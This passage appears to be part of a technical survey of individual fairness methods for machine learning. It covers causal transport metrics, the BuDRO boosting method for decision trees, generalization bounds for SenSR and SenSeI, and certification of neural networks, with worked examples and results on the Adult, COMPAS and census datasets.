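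The method makes such an assumption by requiring additive noise, where each feature is a function of its causes plus an independent noise term. This excludes the model that flips the result, even though that model is consistent with the data. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that additive noise may be too simple for many real causal relationships.

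In their 2023 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues instead learn the metric from pairs of people, using either known distances or labels that mark each pair as close or not. They train a neural network to place people in a space where distance matches these judgements. They found that the close-or-not labels offered the better balance between accuracy and practicality. This method doesn't need causal equations, but someone still has to judge who is similar, as with EXPLORE.

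If the causal model has the right form, estimating it from data adds only limited error. Suppose the error in the estimated metric shrinks in proportion to n^(−η) as the number of people n grows. Ehyaei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to n^(−1/2) and the other to n^(−η). If η is 1/4, a hundred times more data cuts the second term only to about a third. With p = 2, parts of the bound also grow in proportion to 1/δ, so the bound is not very informative for very small balls. If the causal graph is wrong, the estimated metric might not approach the true one, and the guarantee does not apply.

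Later work also uses causality to restrict which populations the ball contains. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) allow only populations that follow the same causal equations as the data and have independent noise terms, though the distributions of those terms may change. In the income example, the search could no longer lower income only for people with high educational talent, because that would make U_I depend on U_E. This restriction addresses the complaint that Wasserstein balls contain unrealistic populations and make models too cautious.

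The causal restriction is hard to compute with, so Ehyaei and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that replaces it with a penalty. They report that, under the restriction, the rate at which the radius can shrink as the data grows no longer depends on the number of features. For an ordinary Wasserstein ball with six features, results that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite imply that halving the radius needed to contain the true population can take 128 times as much data.

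## Decision trees and other models without input gradients

SenSR and SenSeI find the worst case by following the gradient of the loss or output with respect to the model's input. Boosted decision trees have no useful input gradient, although they are among the most common models for tables of personal data. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. Transformers came second with 10%.

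Boosted trees are competitive with neural networks on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with each other and with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, on 1,815 datasets, using default settings and the best model of each type. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees also trained much faster than neural networks.

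### Why the gradient search fails

A decision tree sorts people by thresholds, such as whether they have at least five years of experience, and gives everyone in the same final group the same score. A boosted model adds up the scores of many small trees. Suppose the total is −0.3 just below five years and 0.4 just above. The gradient is zero at both 4.9 and 5.1 years, so it doesn't show that a small move would change the decision.

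SenSR's search would therefore leave every input unchanged, even if the model relied heavily on gender. An audit using this search would find no unfairness. SenSeI's search fails for the same reason.

Boosting does not need this gradient. In each round, the algorithm calculates how quickly each training example's loss would fall as its score rises. It fits a small tree to these numbers, called pseudo-residuals, and adds a fraction of that tree to the model. The pseudo-residuals use derivatives with respect to the model's output, so it does not matter that a tree's output jumps as the input changes. Only the inner search needs replacing, and *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) replaces it in a method called BuDRO.

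### Searching among the people in the data

BuDRO lets probability move only to the features of people in the training data. As in SenSR, a person's label stays the same when their features change. If Emily's label is "invite" and Lakisha's is "reject", moving Emily to Lakisha's features produces an example with Lakisha's features and the label "invite", which is not in the data. BuDRO therefore adds a copy of every training example with the opposite label and an initial weight of zero.

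With finitely many destinations, the search becomes a linear program. Let Π_ij be the probability that moves from person j to the features of person i. The transport cost is C_ij = d_x(x_i, x_j)², and R_ij = ℓ(f(x_i), y_j) is the loss when person j keeps their own label but has person i's features. BuDRO finds

max_Π Σ_ij R_ij Π_ij,

subject to Π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_i Π_ij = 1/n for every j, and Σ_ij C_ij Π_ij ≤ ε.

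The program needs only the model's loss on each person in the training data under each label, so it works for any model that produces a score. Vargo and colleagues suggest using it to audit random forests too. The solution gives a weight to each of the 2n examples, and the next tree trains on the weighted examples.

### A three-person example

Suppose the training data contain Emily, Lakisha and Greg once each. Emily and Greg have the label "invite" and Lakisha has "reject". The current model gives Emily an interview chance of 80%, Lakisha 40% and Greg 60%. As before, the squared distance is 0.01 between Emily and Lakisha and 1 between either of them and Greg. The logarithmic losses R are:

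| Starting person and label | With Emily's features | With Lakisha's features | With Greg's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily, invite | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Lakisha, reject | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Greg, invite | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Let the budget ε be 0.005. Moving Lakisha to Emily's features raises the loss by 1.10 at a transport cost of 0.01, which is an increase of 110 per unit of budget. Moving Emily to Lakisha's features raises it by 69 per unit, and no move to or from Greg's features raises it by more than 0.41 per unit. The plan that raises the average loss most therefore moves all of Lakisha's probability of 1/3, which uses 0.0033 of the budget, and uses the rest to move half of Emily's. The average loss rises from 0.41 to 0.90.

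In the resulting distribution, Emily's features have weight 1/6 with "invite" and 1/3 with "reject". Lakisha's have weight 1/6, all with "invite", and Greg's are unchanged. For this loss, the pseudo-residual is the label (1 for "invite", 0 for "reject") minus the predicted chance of "invite", times the weight, summed over both labels. Emily's pseudo-residual is 1/6 × (1 − 0.8) + 1/3 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.23.

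| | Current chance | Pseudo-residual, ordinary boosting | Pseudo-residual, BuDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 80% | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| Lakisha | 40% | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Greg | 60% | +0.13 | +0.13 |

Ordinary boosting would widen the gap between Emily and Lakisha in the next round, while BuDRO narrows it. Vargo and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, repeating the process reaches the lowest worst-case loss on the training data. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the scores and the trees to fit the pseudo-residuals closely enough.

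### Making the search cheaper

The linear program has n² variables. For the 36,177 training examples in Adult, that is 1.3 billion in every round. The dual problem has only one unknown, the multiplier λ:

inf_{λ ≥ 0} { λε + (1/n) Σ_j max_i [R_ij − λC_ij] }.

BuDRO's dual differs from SenSR's only in that the inner maximum covers the n people in the training set instead of every possible input. BuDRO estimates the dual variable λ from random batches, then maps each person to the person in the training set who attains that maximum, breaking ties at random.

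In the example, the best λ is 69, at which staying and moving to Lakisha tie in Emily's search. The exact solution moves half of her probability to Lakisha. The shortcut must move all or none of it, so it uses either 0.0067 or 0.0033 when the budget is 0.005. One person matters little in a large dataset, but ties are common. The fair metric puts many people at distance zero from each other, and Vargo and colleagues found that such people often have the same prediction after the first round. They say they do not know how close the shortcut comes to the exact plan.

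A smoother version for small datasets spreads each person's probability over all destinations in proportion to exp((R_ij − λC_ij)/γ). A smaller γ concentrates the probability on the destinations with the highest R_ij − λC_ij.

Choosing the destinations still takes n² comparisons per round, most of them between people who are too far apart for a move to be worthwhile. At λ = 69, for instance, Lakisha's loss can rise by at most 1.10, so no move for her with a squared distance above 0.016 is worthwhile. The fair metric stays fixed during training, so a program can list each person's m nearest neighbours once and search only those. With m = 100, each round on Adult would need 3.6 million comparisons instead of 1.3 billion.

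Vargo and colleagues expect this saving to make BuDRO practical wherever ordinary boosted trees are, but the training times they report do not reflect it. On Adult, 1,000 rounds of ordinary boosting took 202 seconds on four processors. BuDRO took 1,456 seconds for 200 rounds on four processors and a graphics card, about 36 times as long per round.

### What the restriction misses

Yurochkin and colleagues consider it a strength of SenSR's unfair map that it can reach kinds of people who are absent from the data, which BuDRO cannot do. In the original three-résumé example, the data contained Emily and Greg but not Lakisha. BuDRO could move Emily only to Greg, at a high transport cost. The worst-case loss would be 0.293 for the model that uses the name and 0.431 for the one that ignores it, so training would choose the unfair model. Adding copies with opposite labels does not help, because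 the copies have the same features as the originals.

Like the reweighting methods described earlier, BuDRO can therefore only change the weights of people already in the data, although it can also give them the opposite label. Unlike those methods, it uses the fair metric to determine how much each shift in weight counts toward the Wasserstein limit.

BuDRO can correct a bias even when one group is only a small minority of the data. Vargo and colleagues simulated 150 loan applicants, of whom 125 lived in mostly white neighbourhoods and 25 in mostly nonwhite ones. Ordinary boosted trees required higher credit scores from applicants in areas with more nonwhite residents, while BuDRO applied a consistent threshold.

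Vargo and colleagues' theory assumes that the population covers the whole input space, so that any ball of radius r < 1 in the fair metric contains at least a share of the population proportional to r^d, where d acts as the dimension of the data. The error from searching only among people in the training data then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of those people. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if d is 1, 64 times if d is 3 and 1,024 times if d is 5. They note that d can be smaller than the number of features, because the metric ignores some directions.

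The theorem also assumes that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of fair distance. A tree that splits on a continuous feature breaks this condition because its loss can jump between two people no matter how close they are. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the models that Vargo and colleagues designed the method for.

Despite the shared mathematics, BuDRO cannot make trees resistant to adversarial attacks, because it searches only the training set and attackers submit altered inputs that are not in it. Vargo and colleagues argue that it can still work for fairness, because a diverse enough dataset already contains the comparable people whom the model should treat alike.

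### Results on three datasets

Vargo and colleagues tested BuDRO with XGBoost, a boosting program, on ten random 80/20 train-test splits of each dataset. They built the fair metrics as in the SenSR paper and compared BuDRO with ordinary boosting, boosting after projection, and boosting after reweighing. Reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders, weights the training examples so that group and outcome appear unrelated.

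The German credit data label 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, and the sensitive attribute was age. BuDRO raised the share of people who kept the same prediction under every personal status, a category that combines gender and marital status, from 92.0% to 97.4%. The gap between people under 25 and older people fell from 0.241 to 0.151. Balanced accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.5%, well within the variation between splits. With projection, 96.0% of people kept the same prediction, the gap was 0.144, and balanced accuracy was 69.8%. These differences from BuDRO are also small compared with the variation between splits.

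On Adult, the tests were the same as for SenSR, and Vargo and colleagues copied the neural network results from that paper.

| Adult | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 84.4% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 0.166 |
| BuDRO | 81.5% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 0.114 |
| Trees with projection | 78.7% | 88.1% | 100% | 0.069 |
| Trees with reweighing | 78.4% | 85.3% | 94.9% | 0.093 |
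| Ordinary neural network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |

BuDRO was 2.6 points more accurate than SenSR and had slightly higher spouse consistency. But ordinary trees had nearly the same spouse consistency as BuDRO, so fair training barely improved that measure. Compared with ordinary trees, BuDRO raised gender-and-race consistency by 4.4 points and reduced the gender gap by about a third, while lowering accuracy by 2.9 points. SenSR improved both kinds of consistency much more over its baseline, a neural network that was less consistent than the ordinary trees.

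The tuning also favours BuDRO. Vargo and colleagues chose its settings after looking at both accuracy and fairness on earlier test splits of the same data, but they tuned ordinary boosting and projection for accuracy alone and used default settings for reweighing. In a wider search over settings, BuDRO matched projection's gender gaps at every accuracy level and had better spouse consistency.

With BuDRO, a larger radius ε generally lowered both accuracy and the group gaps, which gave some of the gradual control that SenSR lacked in Yurochkin and Sun's comparison. This is probably because two real people seldom differ only in sensitive directions, so most moves use some of the budget. That would also explain why ε on Adult was 0.4 for BuDRO and 0.001 for SenSR.

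The COMPAS task was to use seven features to predict which of 5,278 defendants would reoffend within two years. Vargo and colleagues used the smoother version of the search here because many distances are equal when there are so few features.

| COMPAS | Accuracy | Gender consistency | Race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 67.7% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 0.180 | 0.215 |
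| BuDRO | 65.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| Trees with projection | 67.1% | 87.3% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Trees with reweighing | 66.6% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 0.207 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary neural network | 68.2% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 0.246 | 0.228 |
| SenSR | 65.2% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.129 | 0.159 |

BuDRO matched SenSR's accuracy and did better on every fairness measure. But its perfect consistency may reflect a very simple model. With the chosen settings, BuDRO adds 68 trees, each with at most two levels of splits, at a learning rate of 0.000015. Together the trees can change a score by only about 0.002, so they are probably almost identical. If none of them splits on gender or race, changing those entries cannot affect any prediction.

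Projection's 87.3% gender consistency on COMPAS is odd, because removing the gender direction should make it 100%, as projection did for both gender and race on Adult. The projection used on COMPAS may not have removed gender, which would make the method look worse than it is.

### Other methods for trees

*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) avoids gradients in a different way. Its method, FATT, uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that can bound a model's output over a whole region of inputs, so its fairness check can cover people who are not in the data. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies the trees and keeps those that best combine accuracy and fairness. On average, the models were 35–45% fairer than ordinary tree ensembles by the paper's measure. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) continues the work on such checks.

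*FairGBM* (2022) builds fairness constraints into boosting itself, but they concern groups, so the method needs no search for comparable individuals.

A penalty can also work without input gradients if it acts on the outputs of a finished model. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* links similar people in a graph and adjusts the outputs so that they stay close to the originals but differ little between linked people. If the graph contained only Emily and Lakisha, with chances of 80% and 40%, a penalty equal to the squared difference between their new chances would move them to 67% and 53%. Doubling the penalty would give 64% and 56%. The adjustment needs only the model's outputs and a measure of similarity, so it works equally well for trees and neural networks.

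## What can be guaranteed about a trained model

The fairness results so far come from tests that researchers chose, such as swapping names, pronouns or spouses. A guarantee has to cover people and changes that nobody tested. It can fall short if the model is fair on its training data but unfair to new people, if the search misses the worst comparable input, or if the average is good but the model treats a few people very badly.

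### From the training data to new people

Yurochkin and colleagues prove a bound on how far SenSR's worst-case loss on the training data can be from the worst-case loss in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − t, the difference is at most

Δ = 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + Lδ_c D²/√ε + M√(log(2/t)/(2n)).

Here n is the number of training examples, ε the radius of the Wasserstein ball, D the largest distance between two people and M the largest possible loss. L limits how much the loss can change per unit of fair distance. C, the entropy integral, grows with the variety of loss functions that the available models can produce. The learned metric's measure of a move may be off by up to δ_c D². The bound holds for every available model at once, so it applies to the model that training picks after seeing the data.

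On Adult, 80% of the 45,222 people make n = 36,178, and ε is 0.001. With L, D and M all set to 1, the terms are:

| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 48C/√n | Variety of available models | 0.25 × C |
| 48LD²/√(nε) | Estimating the worst case from a sample | 8.0 |
| Lδ_c D²/√ε | Metric error of δ_c = 0.01 | 0.32 |
| M√(log(2/t)/(2n)) | An unlucky sample, at 95% confidence | 0.007 |

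A loss between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 1, so the second term alone makes the bound useless here. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require data from about 230 million people. Even D = 1 is a generous assumption, because two people in Adult who differ in work class, marital status, occupation and relationship are √8 apart in Euclidean distance, before the fair metric reduces any of these differences.

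The metric-error term does not contain n, so it shrinks only if the metric improves. It grows as ε shrinks because the multiplier λ, which can be as large as L/√ε, multiplies every error in the metric. With a single sensitive direction, δ_c is the sine of the angle between the estimated direction and the correct one. A δ_c of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an angle of about half a degree, and an angle of five degrees would raise the term from 0.32 to 2.8. More data may not reduce the metric error, because the FACE algorithm for learning the metric has a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows.

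The condition on L is also hard to satisfy with SenSR's own metric. If two résumés with different names are at distance zero, any finite L requires every available model to have the same loss on both. The theorem then covers only models whose loss already doesn't change along the sensitive directions. A small transport cost κ for sensitive moves avoids this but makes L large. In the earlier linear example, L is 50 at κ = 0.0001, which would raise the 8 to 400.

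### A fair and accurate model must exist

Yurochkin and colleagues also prove that if some available model has a worst-case loss of at most δ* in the population, then the rise from ordinary to worst-case loss is at most δ* + 2Δ for the model SenSR selects. They note that some such condition is unavoidable, because training cannot find a fair and accurate model if none is available.

When labels are biased or noisy, δ* can be large even though a perfectly fair model exists. In the earlier example with applicants at positions A and B, the lowest worst-case loss was 0.24, so with unlimited data the theorem allows a rise of up to 0.24. This barely excludes the ordinary model, which invited 80% at A and 40% at B and has a rise of 0.27. SenSR's solution invites 60% at both positions and has no rise. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest worst-case loss, which nobody can ensure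 for a neural network.

Checking a finished model on new people gives much better numbers, because the bound no longer has to cover every model that training might have chosen. For any fixed λ, the worst-case loss in the population is at most

λε + the population average of sup_{x′} [ℓ(θ; x′, y) − λ d_x(x, x′)²].

Sinha and colleagues' robustness certificate also uses this expression with λ fixed. The supremum always lies between 0 and M, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its sample average can fall below its population average. For the 9,044 people in Adult's test set, with M = 1 and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.013. An auditor must choose λ without using the test set and assume the metric is correct. The auditor also needs the true supremum for each person, which a gradient search does not provide.

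### The bound for SenSeI

Yurochkin and Sun prove a similar result for their penalty R. With probability at least 1 − t, its values on the training data and in the population differ by at most

48(J + D_X D_Y/ε)/√n + D_Y√(log(2/t)/(2n)).

J is an entropy integral for differences in output, D_X is the largest transport cost, and D_Y is the largest possible difference in output. With D_X = D_Y = 1 and the radius of 0.01 used on Adult, the term containing ε is 25 in SenSeI's bound, while the corresponding term in SenSR's bound is 2.5. SenSeI's bound is looser because its proof establishes only that λ is at most D_Y/ε.

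In return, the proof needs no Lipschitz constant, so it allows free directions, although differences in output must still vary continuously with the inputs. It assumes the metric is correct, so it has no term for metric error. Repeating the SenSR argument would add an error of up to 1 for δ_c = 0.01 at this radius. For toxic comments, Yurochkin and Sun set ε to zero, which makes the bound infinite. Their experiments also use squared logit differences, which make D_Y infinite unless the logits are otherwise bounded.

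The penalty has one theoretical advantage over SenSR. Raising its weight ρ tightens the fairness guarantee however noisy the labels are, whereas SenSR's guarantee depends on how accurate a fair model can be. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has R = 0 and a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so the minimum of loss plus ρR is at most 0.69. Ignoring sampling error, a model that reaches this minimum must have R of at most 0.69/ρ, which is 0.14 at ρ = 5 and 0.017 at ρ = 40.

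### Lower and upper bounds

An altered résumé that a gradient search finds is a real example of unfairness, so the search gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the search finds no such résumé, one may still exist. A certificate needs an upper bound on unfairness across all comparable inputs.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a common way to set up the problem. A verifier takes two copies of the network, with inputs that match on all non-sensitive features or lie close together, and checks whether the outputs can differ by more than a tolerance. Exact solvers can either prove that they cannot or return a counterexample, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

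Interval bounds are much faster. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a tiny network. The network takes a sensitive feature x₁ between 0 and 8 and an ordinary feature x₂ between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) and max(0, x₁ − 6x₂). The score is 1 minus a tenth of their sum, and the network accepts anyone with a score of at least zero.

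Each unit lies between 0 and 14, so the score lies between −1.8 and 1. But the units cannot both reach 14 at the same time, because one needs x₂ = 1 and the other needs x₂ = −1. The lowest score anyone can get is −0.6.

This caution can cause false alarms. If the constant in the score were 2 instead of 1, real scores would run from 0.4 to 2 and the network would accept everyone, yet the interval bound would still go down to −0.8. Dividing the range of x₂ into four equal parts and bounding each separately gives a lower bound of 0.1 in every part, which proves that the decision never changes.

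Branch-and-bound programs automate this splitting. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the difference between two copies of a network over all pairs of nearby inputs. The paper is about the reliability of control systems, but the condition it checks has the same form as individual fairness at a single distance. It splits cases by which copy gives a hidden unit the higher value. On 817 test problems, this worked better than splitting on each copy's units separately, though it can still produce false alarms.

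### A certificate for shifted populations

A global certificate covers every possible input, even one as unlikely as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. Covering such cases takes a lot of computation. Wicker and colleagues report that training a network of just 32 hidden units to meet a global condition can take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics cards. A local certificate covers only inputs near one given person. Their paper *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* aims for a guarantee between the two.

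One definition of distributional individual fairness starts with I(x), the largest change in the model's output within fair distance r of a person x. It then averages I(x) over whichever population within Wasserstein distance γ of the data makes that average largest. SenSeI's definition keeps the population fixed and limits how far people can be altered overall, instead of setting a limit r for each person.

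The method computes an upper bound in three steps:

1. Draw a box around each person that contains everyone within fair distance r.
2. Pass the box through the network with interval bounds. The width of the output range is an upper bound on I(x), and computing it takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.
3. To allow for shifts in the population, enlarge each person's r by an extra amount, with an average limit set by γ, and find the division of this allowance that makes the average width largest.

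The box can include points far beyond the fair-metric limit, r, when sensitive directions combine several features. In the earlier hiring example, suppose moves along the direction that mixes experience and career breaks have a transport cost of 0.01 per squared unit instead of zero. For r = 0.05, the box extends 0.30 in experience and 0.40 in career breaks. One of its corners is 0.48 away in the fair metric, nearly ten times the limit. If the transport cost were zero, the box would be unbounded in both features.

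The third step gives an upper bound only if the solver finds the best division, which is not guaranteed. Wicker and colleagues argue that the solver can find it because each person's width grows steadily with the radius, but a solver can still stop at a division that is not the best. Suppose two people's widths are a² and 1.1b², where a + b can be at most 1. At a = 1 and b = 0, every small change lowers the total, so a solver could stop there with a total of 1 and miss the maximum of 1.1. Bounds for the people observed, with γ = 0, do not need this step.

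Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 units on US census data, using r = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The table gives their upper bound on the average change in output, where 1 is the largest possible change.

| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Health insurance: accuracy | Health insurance: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed | 82.0% | 1.000 | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
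| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| Penalty on the bound for observed people | 77.1% | 0.130 | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| Penalty on the bound for shifted populations | 72.5% | 0.042 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

SenSR's bound of 0.995 on income may reflect loose interval bounds for that network rather than an unfair model. The last two methods penalise the bound during training, so their networks are both fairer and easier to bound. Still, anyone who needs a certificate would get almost nothing from SenSR on income, and could get a bound of 0.13 by giving up about one more point of accuracy.

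The method scales much further than global certification. Wicker and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on a laptop in under an hour. But the bounds loosen as networks grow, and even for a network with two layers of 16 units, the upper bound rose to almost ten times the lower bound as γ increased from 0.01 to 0.2.

### Newer certificates

Recent tools still work mainly on small networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) certified predictions on the Adult dataset for two networks, one with layers of 16 and 8 units and one with a single layer of 50. They let the sensitive attribute change freely and the other features change by up to a set radius.

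| Radius for other features | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 + 8 units: people certified | 89% | 81% | 69% | 22% |
| 16 + 8 units: seconds per person | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 50 units: people certified | 87% | 82% | 71% | 27% |
| 50 units: seconds per person | 0.7 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 98.7 |

Whole-domain certificates are harder to obtain. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, cite a study by Biswas and Rajan in which a verifier checked 25 classifiers, proved 19 unfair, could not decide on 6 and certified none. *FairQuant* (2024) is more informative because it reports the percentage of the input domain that it can certify as fair or show to be unfair.

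Zhang and Sun start with a network that is provably fair, usually because it can hardly predict anything yet, and restrict each training update to preserve fairness, so they don't have to check the final model. But their definition requires equal outputs only when the sensitive attribute changes and everything else stays the same. A network that never receives gender as an input automatically meets this definition for gender, even if it infers gender from other features, so certification does not rule out bias through those features.

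Ma and colleagues repair an existing network instead. They first tighten its interval bounds around chosen individuals, then use a mixed-integer solver to adjust the last layer until each individual gets the same decision as every comparable input. The guarantee covers only those individuals and their comparable inputs. Over whole datasets, the repair reduced measured unfairness by 96% on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

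In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Adult records rewritten as sentences. They first trained the word embeddings to place gendered words close together, then tried to prove that replacing such words could not change the predicted income class. They certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with 8 transformer blocks but only 12% for one with 10 blocks, though both models were 88% accurate. They could not tell whether the larger model was less fair or just harder to verify.

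### What an average can hide

Suppose a model screens 10,000 applicants. For 50 of them, a different name would shift their chance of an interview by 90 percentage points, and for the rest it would make no difference. The average shift is 0.45 points. A second model, in which a different name shifts every applicant's chance by 0.45 points, has the same average, but few people would call the two models equally fair.

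By Markov's inequality, the share of people with a change of at least τ is at most the average change divided by τ. An average of 0.0045 allows at most 0.9% of people to have a change of 50 points or more, and at most 0.5% to have one of 90 points or more. The first model reaches the 0.5% limit exactly. The inequality does not determine who is affected, so all 50 people in the first model could belong to the same small minority.

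Protecting such a group by limiting the average would require an extremely low threshold. If a group makes up 0.5% of applicants, the average must be below 0.000005 to guarantee that at most 1% of its members have a change of 10 points or more. Sampling error is far larger than that. If an audit of 9,044 people found an average of zero, the population average could still be as high as 0.013 at 95% confidence, which would allow 13% of people to have a change of 10 points.

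Group certificates do not solve this problem, because they also bound averages. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds a model's average loss over nearby populations in which each outcome is equally common in every group. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) checks group fairness over a Wasserstein ball.

Yurochkin and Sun chose an average partly because no finite sample can rule out unfairness to kinds of people who almost never appear. But counting people gives a much stronger guarantee than averaging does from the same sample. If local certificates showed that all 9,044 people had changes below 10 points, then at most 0.033% of the population could have a change of 10 points or more, at 95% confidence. Tumlin and colleagues count people in this way, though their percentages are still far from 100%. For people who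 fail, *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) measures the severity of the violation by the number of clearly different outcomes one person can receive.

A local certificate can also protect someone when a decision is made about them. Wicker and colleagues suggest using their interval bound this way because it is fast enough to run with every prediction. An employer could accept the model's answer when the bound proves that no comparable résumé would get a different one, and have a person review the other applications.
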